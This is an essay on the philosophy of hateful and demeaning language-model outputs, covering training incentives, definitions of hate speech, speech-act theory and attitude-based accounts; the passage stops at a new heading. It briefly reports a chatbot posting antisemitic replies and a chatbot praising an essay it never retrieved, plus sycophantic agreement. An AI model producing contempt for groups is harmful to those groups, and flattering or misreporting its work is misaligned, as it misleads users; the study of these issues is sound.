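# Moderating Demeaning and Hateful Outputs from Language Models

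## What demeaning and hateful outputs are

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, called its output, in reply to a prompt. Chatbots and writing assistants run on such models. Most outputs are harmless, but hateful outputs attack people, or express contempt for them, because of their race, religion, sex, sexuality, disability or another trait protected by law or company policy. People who share such a trait form a protected group. Demeaning outputs are a wider class that represents a group as lower in worth or standing, with or without open hostility. For example, a story in which every woman is there only to look attractive can be demeaning even if nothing in it sounds angry.

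Lawyers and philosophers have argued about hateful speech for decades, mostly with a human speaker in mind, someone with beliefs and feelings whom other people can blame. It is doubtful that a language model fits this description. The developer who trained the model, the deployer who offers it in a product and the user who types the prompt all contribute to the output, and it can easily happen that none of them wrote or wanted the offending sentence.

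### Where the contempt comes from

A natural language, for the purposes of this technology, is a probability distribution over strings of words: people write some strings often, some rarely and most of them never. A language model is a second distribution that tries to match the first. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, writes the human distribution as p_L and the model's as p_M, and the standard measure of the gap between them is relative entropy:

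D(p_L ‖ p_M) = Σ p_L(w) · log [ p_L(w) / p_M(w) ]

The sum runs over all strings w, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can observe p_L directly, so developers instead minimise cross-entropy on a huge sample of human writing. To generate text, the software computes the probability of each possible next word given the prompt, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

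The formula weights each string by how often people write it, and the penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for a string that people do write approaches zero. Because people write hateful strings, a model that treated them as impossible would score worse than one that matched their actual frequency. Training on raw text therefore rewards a model for reproducing human contempt along with grammar and geography, without anyone instructing it to. A prompt in the style of an extremist forum will make an extremist continuation likely.

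Resnik argues that besides copying ugly sentences, a model that imitates human text this well has probably captured some of the thinking behind the text, including stereotypes. English text suggests that nurses work in healthcare, often wear blue on the job, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, and the blue clothing is a harmless regularity. The dress is a regularity too, but a considerate party guest would not use it to guess that the woman in the dress is a nurse and the man in the suit is not. All three associations appear in the training text as words that occur together, and nothing in the training objective marks one as unfit for use.

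Developers follow this first stage with further training on human feedback, and often with filters. Resnik doubts that such measures fix the underlying problem. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that even after such measures, models gave flattering descriptions of African Americans when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African American dialect. Resnik calls harmful bias "inevitable", which is probably a stronger claim than the argument supports. The nurse example shows that training on raw text cannot separate acceptable patterns from unacceptable ones, but how rare later training can make the unacceptable ones is an empirical question.

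### Competing definitions of hate speech

There is no agreed definition of hate speech by which to judge these outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who lists four possible bases for a definition: the harm the speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the kinds of words it contains, and its bearing on dignity. Some philosophers would add the speaker's hatred. The choice of definition matters even for ordinary examples. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh includes a slogan telling Arabs to get out of France among his examples of speech that various countries have punished or tried to punish. A milder sentence saying that only French nationals should live in France has roughly the same content.

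A definition based on harm may separate the slogan from the milder sentence. The philosopher Susan Brison counts speech as hateful when it vilifies people for traits such as race or religion and either does so face to face, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or amounts to libel of a group. The slogan plausibly intimidates people. Whether the milder sentence does depends on who hears it and where.

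A definition based on content can treat crude and polite hate speech alike. Parekh's covers speech that "expresses, encourages, stirs up, or incites hatred" against a group, however smoothly the speaker puts it. But "expresses" could mean either that the speech signals the speaker's state of mind or that it tends to arouse animosity in an audience. The ambiguity matters little for a human bigot, whose speech usually does both, but a language model may have no state of mind to signal, so whether its output counts as hate speech can depend on which sense one picks. Content definitions also need some way to spare fierce but legitimate argument. Post relies on prevailing norms of respectful behaviour, but the Encyclopedia notes that minorities whose opinions carry little weight have had little say in those norms.

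Definitions by type of word are the easiest to implement in software, since a program can search for slurs. But they are both too narrow and too broad. Neither sentence about France contains a slur, but a novel might, and so could a conversation among members of the group the slur targets.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, bases his account on dignity, meaning a person's basic social standing as an equal. On his view, a flyer telling Muslims to get out gradually erodes the assurance of equal standing that everyone is entitled to. Germany's penal code has a provision based on a similar idea. The drawback of this account is its breadth, since a good deal of contentious politics involves questioning some group's standing. It could well cover the milder sentence about France.

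The view that hate speech expresses hate is now a minority one, though it sounds like a truism. Marques, in *The Expression of Hate in Hate Speech*, defends it against Waldron, who thinks talk of hate distracts regulators into policing feelings, and against Alexander Brown and Katharine Gelber, who both deny that the emotion is essential. In Marques's account, an utterance that uses a slur presupposes contempt for its target, and if the audience lets the remark pass, that contempt becomes part of the conversation's shared background. The derogation is part of the word's meaning and does not depend only on the speaker's intentions, so even a theory centred on hatred can draw on the words used when the speaker's feelings are unclear.

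Official definitions tend to mix these ingredients. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* quotes UNESCO's definition, which covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. This definition doesn't require the speaker to feel anything or anyone to be injured, so it is easy to extend to a machine. Brown concludes that "hate speech" has a family of meanings with no single core. Post concludes, more practically, that people should choose the definition that serves their purpose. That seems right for model outputs, because a company deciding what to block has a different purpose from a court deciding whom to punish.

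### Austin's three layers

Much of the recent debate uses terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) treats speaking as a way of acting. When someone at dinner asks, "Can you pass the salt?", the locution is those words in that order. The illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, which here is to make a request. The perlocution is what the request brings about, whether the hearer passes the salt or passes the pepper instead. The speaker could have made the same request by saying that the food needs salt, so the hearer has to work out from the words and the setting which act the speaker has performed. Austin calls this step uptake.

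A "Whites Only" sign at a hotel harms people in two ways. It humiliates them and causes them to walk away, which are perlocutionary effects. It also excludes people and ranks them by announcing the rule. Philosophers call the first kind of harm consequential, because it follows from speech, and the second constitutive, because it occurs in the speaking. The Encyclopedia warns against drawing the line too sharply. An illocutionary act is incomplete without uptake, which happens in a hearer, so the act depends partly on one of its own effects.

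This is difficult to apply to machines. Traditional speech-act theory often identifies the illocution by the speaker's intention, as when the guest meant to ask for the salt, but a language model may have no intentions of the relevant kind.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an early taxonomy of model risks, distinguished language that promotes stereotypes, language that excludes people who live outside prevailing norms, and "toxic" language that incites violence or causes offence. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) objects that writing on AI uses "harm" both for what a system does and for what results from it. Corvi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, use J. L. Austin's speech act theory to separate the two. What the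 system does is an illocutionary act, and the harm is a perlocutionary effect of that act. They leave intention out of their account because, in their view, models have none, and an output gets its meaning from human readers, who interpret it by the conventions they apply to one another.

The definitions of stereotyping, demeaning and erasure all concern how an utterance sorts people. A stereotyping act treats the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and it makes the trait in question a condition of authentic membership. For example, a sentence describing gay men as unmasculine groups them together, contrasts them with straight men, and implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. A demeaning act also sets a group apart and takes power away from it, but it sets no standard for authentic membership. A sentence calling bisexual people messed up is demeaning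 because it stigmatises them as deviant. Erasure denies or minimises differences, as when someone claims that bisexuality doesn't exist or dismisses a group's history of persecution.

Both stereotyping and demeaning outputs can sound complimentary, so hostility doesn't distinguish them. Corvi and colleagues count effusive praise for a group's bravery in adversity as demeaning, because it reduces people to a single trait. The distinction between the two categories is thin. Two careful readers could disagree about whether an insulting generalisation also sets a standard for membership in the group, but for most practical purposes their disagreement would matter little. A stereotype that places a group lower than others is demeaning in the ordinary, broader sense, however Corvi and colleagues classify it.

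All three acts entrench a harmful social hierarchy. A hierarchy here is a systematic arrangement that gives some people more power, status and opportunity than others, and entrenching it means making it more firmly established. An utterance can bring a hierarchy to mind, or "activate" it in the framework's terms, without entrenching it. For example, asking where the local gay community likes to meet activates the hierarchy of sexual orientations but doesn't strengthen it. To entrench a hierarchy, an utterance has to do something more, such as present the ranking as right, give a reason for it, urge people to act on it, or redraw it so that some group is no longer included.

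According to Corvi and colleagues, a system entrenches the hierarchy when it generates the output, because the act of reproducing a representation of the hierarchy cements it. Changed beliefs and hurt feelings may come at the same time or later.

This fits poorly with their account of meaning. If an output means something only through a reader's uptake, then a sentence nobody has read has not yet demeaned anyone, and it is hard to see how it could have entrenched a hierarchy. The gap between generation and reading hardly matters in a live chat, where it lasts seconds, but it matters a great deal for text that goes straight into a file. The framework also doesn't measure entrenchment. It is useful for helping annotators recognise acts that are supposed to entrench hierarchies, but other evidence is needed to show whether, and how far, those acts do so. Chien and Danks (2024), whose taxonomy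 Corvi and colleagues discuss as a complement to their own, instead look for the harm in people's psychological states, for example in stress and in how people understand their own identities.

### Harm, attitude and meaning

Agreeing on these terms leaves open what is bad about a hateful output. On a harm-based account, hateful speech is objectionable because of what it does to people, while on a wrong-based account it is objectionable in itself, whatever its effects.

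The clearest cases for the wrong-based side come from the theory of discrimination. *Harmless Discrimination* (Slavny and Parr 2015) imagines Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who rejects dark-skinned applicants because she dislikes their company. She also uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford, which they would like just as well, and she hides all this well enough that no culture of racism develops. Most people will still think she acts wrongly, even though nobody ends up worse off. A defender of the harm-based account can reply that the rejection is itself an injury, perhaps to the applicant's dignity, and that the Oxford place only compensates for it. Slavny and Parr therefore add a second case, in which a firm's staff vote on new appointments. One voter opposes an applicant because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already settled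 on hiring her, so his vote doesn't affect her. One could insist that it still harms her dignity, but when an act changes nobody's life or feelings, calling it harmful begins to look like another way of saying that it is wrong.

DiFranco and Morgan, in *No Harm, Still Foul*, also argue that using a slur can be wrong even when it harms no one. In one example, two bigots use a slur in a conversation no one else can hear, and both are already as prejudiced as they can be, so the word changes nothing. In another, a bigot mutters a slur alone. If only effects mattered, a hardened bigot would have a better excuse than a mild one, whom the habit might make more prejudiced. Wodak (2024), in *Regulating speech*, likewise calls a focus on harm misguided, partly because it is hard to support the claim that ordinary speech is harmful.

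People who think demeaning speech is wrong apart from the harm it causes disagree about what makes it wrong. Attitude-based accounts locate the wrong in the contempt or hatred the speaker expresses. Larry Alexander takes this kind of view of discrimination, which he considers wrong when the intention behind it denies the victim's equal moral status. DiFranco and Morgan hold that expressing a derogatory attitude means both manifesting and endorsing it, and that expressing a morally defective attitude is wrong, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. They do not require sincerity, so an undercover agent who uses slurs to keep his place among white supremacists still expresses contempt, even though he does not feel it.

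Meaning-based accounts hold that an act is wrong because of what it publicly means, whatever the agent thinks. For Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, the act is wrong when it conveys that someone is unworthy of equal concern. For T. M. Scanlon, it is wrong when the victims can reasonably attribute an offensive meaning to it. An example from McDonald (2024), in *Dehumanizing Speech*, shows why this view is appealing. A child who repeats a sexist insult without understanding it has no contempt to express, but an adult will still explain that the word is derogatory and that the child should not use it. A language model is in some ways like that child, and Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, apply Hellman's account to models, including its second requirement that the demeaning party must have social power.

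### Six cases

Definitions and theories are easier to judge against particulars, and six situations are enough to set them at odds.

Nearly every definition covers a public reply in which a chatbot expresses unprompted contempt for an ethnic group. Grok, xAI's chatbot, did this on X in July 2025 in a series of antisemitic posts. The case is unclear only under attitude-based accounts, because no one plainly holds the attitude.

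A user alone at home might ask a language model for a joke that demeans some group, laugh at it and close the window. This case resembles DiFranco and Morgan's solitary bigot, except that a company's product supplied the words. If the user's views were already fixed, a harm-based account offers little basis for objecting to the joke.

A search for slurs would flag convincing dialogue that a model wrote for a novelist's bigoted character, although according to the Encyclopedia, it is odd to call this kind of artistic use hate speech. But DiFranco and Morgan point out that a speaker can endorse contempt while pretending only to report it, so whether quoted contempt is hateful depends on context. Blocking such requests also has a downside. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) raises the question "whose stories won't be told?", noting how widely people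 now use these tools for creative writing.

Engineers sometimes have a model write several thousand hateful sentences to test a filter. Corvi and colleagues take their examples from ToxiGen, a large dataset of machine-generated sentences for training classifiers to detect implicit toxicity. Their claim about timing matters most in such cases because, taken literally, it means that each hateful sentence in such a dataset entrenched a hierarchy as the model generated it, even though the purpose was to catch sentences like it.

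A story generator can demean women without using a slur, for example by repeatedly writing them as powerless when given neutral openings. Yun and colleagues build their argument on a study of this pattern by Lucy and Bamman (2021), who prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model long since superseded, with single sentences about characters from 402 contemporary English novels. Stories about feminine characters tended towards family, emotions and body parts, while those about masculine characters tended towards politics, war, sports and crime. The difference persisted when the prompts were otherwise identical, and adding words associated with power to a feminine character's prompt did not eliminate it. Any one of these stories might be unobjectionable, since plenty of good fiction has a powerless heroine. The demeaning pattern appears only across many outputs, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that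 their framework examines particular behaviours, not distributions.

Last, a member of a group may ask for text that uses a slur the group has reclaimed, perhaps for a poem or a party invitation. Reclaiming a slur means reversing its negative force, and Tech Policy Press describes the practice as especially hard for content moderation. A filter that only checks for particular words will block the request, and *Identity-related Speech Suppression* cites earlier findings that moderation systems wrongly flag speech by and about marginalised people more often than other speech. But people usually defend the use of a reclaimed slur on the grounds that the speaker belongs to the group, and the model doesn't belong to any group.

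## Whether the wrong depends on a speaker's attitude

Attitude-based accounts of hateful speech seem to fit language models badly. If hateful speech is wrong because of the contempt a speaker expresses, and a model feels no contempt, then perhaps nothing is wrong with its hateful outputs beyond whatever harm they do. Whether this follows depends on whether a speaker can express contempt without feeling it.

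### The inheritance principle

In *No Harm, Still Foul*, DiFranco and Morgan separate three senses of "express", taken from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Dorit Bar-On. A sentence expresses a thought in the semantic sense when it conventionally represents that thought. Behaviour expresses a state in the causal sense when the state causes it, as pain causes a wince. A person expresses a state in the action sense by intentionally doing something. They think only this last sense matters morally.

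Expressing an attitude in this sense means endorsing it as well as manifesting it. A patient who wants to change might admit to her therapist that she hates gay people. Her sentence means what it would mean if a committed bigot said it, and hatred may well have caused it. But she is reporting the hatred without endorsing it, so she can immediately disavow it without contradicting herself, whereas the bigot can't because he commits himself to the hatred by speaking as he does.

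According to the inheritance principle, expressing a morally defective derogatory attitude is pro tanto wrong, meaning that something is always wrong with it even if other considerations outweigh that. DiFranco and Morgan adapt an example from Steven Kelman, in which an old man in Nazi Germany detests the regime but could protect his life and his pension by flying the flag and saluting. His acquaintances think him eccentric and nobody listens to his politics, so the gesture would influence no one, but he still has a good reason not to make it.

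For the principle to work, some attitudes must be defective whatever their effects. DiFranco and Morgan borrow the idea of affective openness from the philosopher Macalester Bell. An affectively open person meets others without hostility, unless they have given good reason for it, and is ready to appreciate their good qualities. Racial contempt closes a person off, even a racist hermit who will never meet the people he despises, because he would ignore their good qualities if he did. He also controls his muttering in a way that he does not control his feelings, so he can deserve blame for the muttering even if he doesn't for the feelings.

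A defender of a harm-based account could say that the solitary bigot's muttering is wrong because it sustains his bigotry, or because it breaks a rule against slurs that is beneficial overall. DiFranco and Morgan answer the first suggestion by supposing that social media would sustain his bigotry anyway. They answer the second by imagining an island to which a society has banished all its racists. A rule permitting racist jokes there might make the islanders happier and hurt nobody, yet the jokes still seem wrong. These replies persuade only readers who share that intuition, and the intuition may really be about the islanders' characters rather than their jokes. This possibility matters for language models because there may be no character behind a model's output.

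### Hate as a presupposition

Marques defends a version of the attitude-based account that depends less on the individual speaker. She treats emotions as appraisals that may or may not fit their objects. Fear fits a box jellyfish, which can kill, but not a daisy. Contempt fits only a person who is beneath equal consideration, if there are any such people, and hatred fits only someone malevolent. A slur presupposes that contempt fits the group it names, and hate speech presupposes that hatred does. Once listeners take such an appraisal for granted, they may come to accept violence in the wrong conditions.

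Marques reaches this formulation by criticizing two simpler ones. The linguist Philippe Schlenker proposed that a slur presupposes that the speaker believes the group to be despicable. But a listener can agree that the speaker believes this and still object to the slur. Josep Macià proposed instead that a slur presupposes a disposition, shared by speaker and audience, to treat the group with contempt. Marques imagines an audience who have just learned in diversity training that they have racist dispositions. They would accept Macià's presupposition as true but still reject the slur, because they reject the idea that the group deserves contempt.

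The difference matters for machine-generated text because a language model may have no beliefs. On Schlenker's proposal, a slur in a model's output would presuppose something about the model's beliefs. On Marques's, it presupposes something about the people the slur refers to, regardless of who or what produced the word.

Marques also denies that the speaker must feel hatred. One of Alexander Brown's counterexamples is a fundamentalist who tells women outside a lesbian bar that they will go to hell unless they repent. Brown thinks the man may be expressing religious belief and not hatred. Marques replies that his sentence can convey that lesbians are evil and deserve hatred. She adds that disgust is a component of hatred, and that accosting strangers in the street takes a good deal of anger. Unlike her point about anger, her point about what the sentence conveys also applies to a chatbot.

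Marques's account also requires that somebody go along with the presupposition, which is hard to apply to language models. She warns against assuming too easily that anyone has. If she strode into an office and rudely demanded coffee, and everyone ignored her, their silence would not make her rudeness acceptable. By the same reasoning, a user who scrolls past a hateful output has not accepted its presupposition. And when one person is alone with a chatbot, it is hard to say what a shared assumption would be, although that person's own assumptions can shift.

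### The no-attitude argument

The argument against applying these accounts to models is short:

1. Hateful speech is wrong because it expresses a morally defective attitude.
2. A language model has no attitudes.
3. So a model's hateful output is not wrong in this way.

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, call it "by far the dominant view" that current models have no beliefs, desires or emotions. When a chatbot outputs an apology, they write, it cannot thereby be sorry. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, applies the same thought to slurs. A model can generate insulting language but cannot insult anyone, because an insult requires an intention to offend, an understanding of the words, and the conscious feeling that gives human insults their character.

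The argument is invalid as it stands, at least against DiFranco and Morgan, because they deny that a speaker must have the attitude he expresses. They describe Jack, who pledges allegiance to a white supremacist organisation for the business contacts. Jack does not share its views, but he has endorsed them, much as a liar vouches for a claim he disbelieves. If this is right, Aytekin's demand for conscious feeling is too strong, since a calculating politician can insult a minority without feeling any anger. The demand for understanding is more plausible, since someone who repeats a foreign slur without knowing what it means hasn't obviously insulted anyone.

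The argument need not rely on feelings. Expressing contempt in the action sense takes an intentional act that commits the agent to it. Jack knows what he is committing himself to, and other people can later hold him to it or reproach him for it. A model, on the usual view, performs no intentional acts and takes on no commitments. If a user next asks for a tribute to the group that the last output disparaged, the model will write one. *Beyond Bullshit* makes a parallel case that chatbots can only imitate apologies, because apologizing also requires an agent with certain capacities. If both arguments are right, a chatbot that produces a hateful output and then apologizes expresses neither contempt nor remorse.

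This second version is much harder to answer. Still, its first premise supports only a modest conclusion, because contempt might be one of several things wrong with hateful speech. DiFranco and Morgan count a slur's bad effects as a separate reason not to utter it. Aytekin argues in the second part of the essay on AI slurs that a slur keeps its historical and emotional charge when a machine produces it, so people who take offence are not confused. Someone could accept every step of the no-attitude argument and still agree with Aytekin.

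Language models also bring out a tension within *No Harm, Still Foul*. DiFranco and Morgan define an act of slurring from the target's side, as any act that a member of the group could reasonably interpret as disparaging them for belonging to it. They take this standard from sexual harassment law, where courts have asked how a reasonable person in the victim's position would see the conduct. One advantage, they say, is that critics don't have to read the speaker's mind, and that even an "accidental derogator" has done something there was moral reason not to do. But they define expression from the speaker's side, as requiring an intentional act of endorsement.

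For human speakers the two tests usually agree, because words that a target could reasonably take as contempt are usually words with which somebody has endorsed contempt. With a model, the target could reasonably take the words as contempt even though nobody has endorsed it. If the target's interpretation matters as evidence of an endorsement, learning that a machine wrote the words defeats that evidence. If the interpretation is itself what makes the words wrong, a model's outputs can be wrong in the same way as speech. The first reading fits the text better, since DiFranco and Morgan say that the moral evaluation applies to the intentional act. The second drops the attitude requirement and turns the theory into a meaning-based account like Deborah Hellman's.

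### Whether a model says anything

Some philosophers doubt that a hateful output is language at all, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. Connolly writes in *Conversations with Chatbots* that philosophers have built their theories of conversation around intentions and beliefs, but that nothing in the way engineers build chatbots gives good reason to credit them with either.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs, however useful, have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions. Their main evidence comes from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. They think most people would judge her statement false, even though her listeners can see the object and have a true interpretation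 available. They conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to words that seem to have only one meaning, because any string of letters could have belonged to another language with other conventions, and only a speaker's intention selects the language in use. On this view, an apparent slur in a model's output has no literal meaning.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that even for people, intentions don't determine which words a speaker has used or what those words mean. A trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has still used the word "rats" with its ordinary meaning, so he has said something false and loses the point. Similarly, if a doctor means to text her child about a test at four o'clock but sends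 the message to a nurse, who then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

On their view, a word gets its identity from its history, which runs from a speaker's mental store of words, through the people the speaker learned it from, back to whoever coined it. A model trained on human writing picks up words from the same history, whereas a wave that happens to leave letters in the sand does not. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that linguistic meaning depends on a language that already exists.

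The examples of Sita's bat and the contestant's rats support opposite conclusions, but the rats are probably the better guide to hateful outputs. Intentions seem most necessary when a passage is ambiguous, and most hateful passages are not seriously ambiguous. Some slurs also have innocent meanings, but the surrounding sentences usually settle which one is meant. Stone and Stojnić also point out that critics of chatbots have to assume the outputs mean something. Nobody can complain that an output is false, flattering, or contemptuous of Muslims without assuming that it has content.

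This conclusion weakens the no-attitude argument less than one might expect. Stone and Stojnić distinguish the claim that an output is meaningful from the claim that the chatbot has said or meant anything. If they are right, and Marques is right about slurs, then an output containing a slur presupposes that its target deserves contempt, but it expresses contempt only in the semantic sense. The patient in therapy also produces a sentence with hateful content, and *No Harm, Still Foul* finds nothing wrong with this.

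In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) tries to keep the view that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless without concluding that everyone who uses a chatbot is deluded. He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which an object becomes a prop when people use it to decide what to imagine. On stage, a banana can serve as the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. A chatbot's text is likewise a prop, and the user imagines a character who is speaking. Mallory's example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory doubts that she was deluded, because if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching off the computer at night.

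Applied to hateful outputs, fictionalism implies that a fictional character has insulted a real group, since Walton's fictions can include real things, as *A Tale of Two Cities* includes Paris. The closest comparison is a villain's speech in a play, but an audience might ask why somebody wrote that speech, whereas nobody wrote the model's output. Fictionalism works best for users who know they are talking to software. Mallory concedes that a person who argues with a Twitter bot, believing it to be human, is not playing a game of make-believe. Fictionalism therefore doesn't cover many of the public cases, in which readers come across hateful text without knowing what produced it.

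In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens starts from the case of an employee who receives an email that makes a promise, gives an order or offers a job, and can't tell whether a person wrote it. One option is to recognise promises and orders only from authors known to be human. That preserves the traditional theory of speech acts, but people could no longer rely on promises made by email. The other option is to let machine text count, which requires explaining how a speech act can occur without an intention. Appealing to the audience's uptake doesn't obviously help, because most theorists define uptake as recognising what the speaker intended. Corvi and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their account leaves out intention, so it needs a kind of uptake based on recognising a convention.

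Insults illustrate the dilemma. On the restrictive option, an employee who opens an anonymous email full of contempt for her religion could not know whether anyone had insulted her until she found out who wrote it. This is odd but not absurd, since learning that no one had insulted her would plausibly make some difference to her. Cousens prefers the permissive option, and grounds the force of an utterance in what it adds to the "conversational score", David Lewis's term for the running record of what a conversation has established. Marques likewise holds that hate speech changes this record. An output could then count as an act of derogation, but this would not show that anybody had endorsed the derogation, as the inheritance principle requires.

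A final proposal is that a model's output can express attitudes even though the model has none of its own. Dogkas argues in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* that when a model produces moral language, it works as a kind of mirror, expressing a compressed statistical average of the human attitudes in its training text.

The word "average" is misleading. Averaging a million people's feelings about immigrants may yield an attitude that none of them holds, and it isn't clear that such an attitude can be defective in Bell's sense, since there is nobody for it to close off. A model also doesn't simply return the average, because its output depends heavily on the prompt. The proposal is left with the causal link between contempt in the training text and contempt in the output. Because of that link, a hateful output can be good evidence of contempt in the society that supplied the text,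 but that doesn't make the output an endorsement of the contempt.

### If models had attitudes

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose work Stone and Stojnić discuss, reject the second premise. They defend what they call the "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that believes, desires and asserts things. They argue that people who deal with chatbots routinely understand them in these terms, and that the resulting descriptions are too reliable to dismiss.

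Stone and Stojnić think that the way developers train chatbots counts against crediting them with intentions. Training rewards particular texts, and nothing guarantees that the reward will follow what the texts mean. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. A sycophantic system might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because the reward favours "Yes" whatever comes after it. They add that an intention is normally a commitment that rules out some later choices, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's optimisation involves any such commitment. In their view, newer systems that retrieve documents or write out their reasoning are no easier to credit with intentions. This is debatable for a system that keeps to a plan through a long task, since keeping to a plan is a large part of what philosophers mean by a commitment.

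If models did have attitudes, some hateful outputs would be ordinary cases of expressed contempt, and the inheritance principle would apply to them directly. But attitudes would not always be enough, because a model with beliefs could write a bigot's dialogue without endorsing it any more than an actor endorses his lines. Contempt would not be strictly necessary either, because a model capable of committing itself could do what Jack does. The capacity to endorse something matters most, and a system might acquire it long before or long after anything like emotion.

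It is less clear how much a sincere attitude behind the output would change for the people on the receiving end. Stone and Stojnić discuss a writer, Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. They then ask what would follow if a more advanced system did read like an editor and was stunned. They say over-the-top flattery would still be a bad way to treat a writer, even if it were sincere. The same seems true of contempt. If the output came from sincere hatred, people would have someone to blame, but most of what they object to in the text would be there without it.

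### Whether the attitude belongs to a person

The most natural reply to the no-attitude argument is that the relevant attitude is the user's. When a user asks for a passage ridiculing disabled people and posts it under his own name, the model's state of mind is as irrelevant as a typewriter's. Posting is an intentional act by which he endorses the passage, so the inheritance principle applies without adjustment.

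The attitude is harder to find when the user asked for nothing hateful. With older text-generating software, such as the systems that produce a bank's form letters or a railway station's signs, the designers decided what each message would say, so one can treat the software as speaking for them. Stone and Stojnić deny that this works for chatbots, because no designer chose the words or determined what they would convey. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the idea that chatbots are proxies for people, because it does not settle who is responsible for what chatbots produce.

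A developer does, however, choose a product's general character. In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich apply this point to companion apps that simulate a girlfriend. They grant that a chatbot's individual outputs may not generally be speech. But the app as a whole offers its mostly male users a partner who can't reject them, whose personality they pick from a menu, and whom they can delete or replace. Holdier and Weirich argue that a system designed this way functions as a speaker and ranks real women as inferior. They consider this unjust whether or not any user goes on to treat women worse, and compare the apps to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures even if no viewer acts on it.

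Their argument is most convincing when a company puts the message into its own words. They cite a sex toy with a built-in chatbot, advertised by its makers as a replacement for modern women. People wrote that advertisement, so the contempt is theirs and the model hardly matters. Other companion apps are less clear, because a designer who makes a simulated partner endlessly agreeable may be thinking only about subscriptions. That motive is no excuse if the design endorses a demeaning view, just as wanting business contacts was no excuse for Jack. But Jack pledged himself to a stated creed, and reading a menu of personality traits as a creed takes some interpretation.

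General-purpose chatbots raise the same question about tone. A developer who instructs a model to mock a particular religion has endorsed the mockery, even if the motive is commercial. But asking for an irreverent style, or removing some filters, endorses only irreverence, and it would be a stretch to say that the developer expressed every contemptuous sentence that followed. DiFranco and Morgan allow that well-meaning speakers can slur unintentionally, when they repeat slurs so freely that members of the group could reasonably see a lack of respect. A company that keeps selling a system after learning that it disparages some group might show a similar lack of respect. The fault would then be the company's indifference, and it would be the same for every hateful output the company could have prevented, regardless of content.

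When a chatbot answers an innocent question with contemptuous words about an ethnic group, perhaps no one has expressed contempt in the action sense. Yet this is the case where a member of the group has the strongest grounds for reading the words as contempt. An attitude-based account gives grounds to fault the company for carelessness, but it does not easily explain why the output itself seems objectionable.

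### The joke, the novel and the filter test

The account does better with cases in which a person asked for the text. A user alone who requests a joke demeaning some group, because he enjoys seeing it demeaned, is close to the bigot who mutters to himself. His request and his laughter express and endorse contempt, so he acts wrongly even if nobody is affected, and his request would still be wrong if the model refused. Another user might type the same request to test the safeguards. She endorses nothing, and if the model produces the same joke, neither she nor the model has expressed contempt.

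van der Rijt and colleagues report that Microsoft's Copilot, when they pressed it for an offensive joke, produced a line about considering the impact that jokes can have. They present this as something that may look like a value judgement. Consistency requires treating the two possible replies alike. If a model that outputs the joke expresses no contempt, then a model that outputs the reproach expresses no disapproval, and the reproach has to justify itself by what it does for users.

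The novelist who wants lines for a bigoted character relies on the difference between using a slur and mentioning it. But a quotation can still endorse contempt. DiFranco and Morgan give the example of a 2016 rally where Donald Trump repeated a supporter's vulgar insult of a rival to the crowd while calling it terrible. For academic writing, where mentioning a slur can serve a purpose, they recommend at most one uncensored example, and a milder slur where one will do. Those limits don't suit fiction very well, since a bigot who uses one mild slur in a whole novel may not be believable. But fiction still raises the question of whether a reader from the targeted group could reasonably see the author as sharing the character's contempt. The answer depends on the finished book, and a model asked for one scene has little to go on, because the same scene might appear in a good novel or in a piece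 of propaganda.

Engineers who generate thousands of hateful sentences to test a filter endorse none of them. They want the sentences so they can block others like them, and everyone involved understands this, which is one of the conditions DiFranco and Morgan set for mentioning slurs in a seminar. By the inheritance principle, the engineers do nothing wrong in generating the file, though its effect on the people who must read and label it is a separate consideration. This verdict depends on people knowing what the file is for. If someone posted the sentences online without explaining their purpose, a member of one of the targeted groups could reasonably take them for real contempt, even though no one had felt it or meant to endorse it.

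## Whether an output can lower a group's status without anyone meaning it

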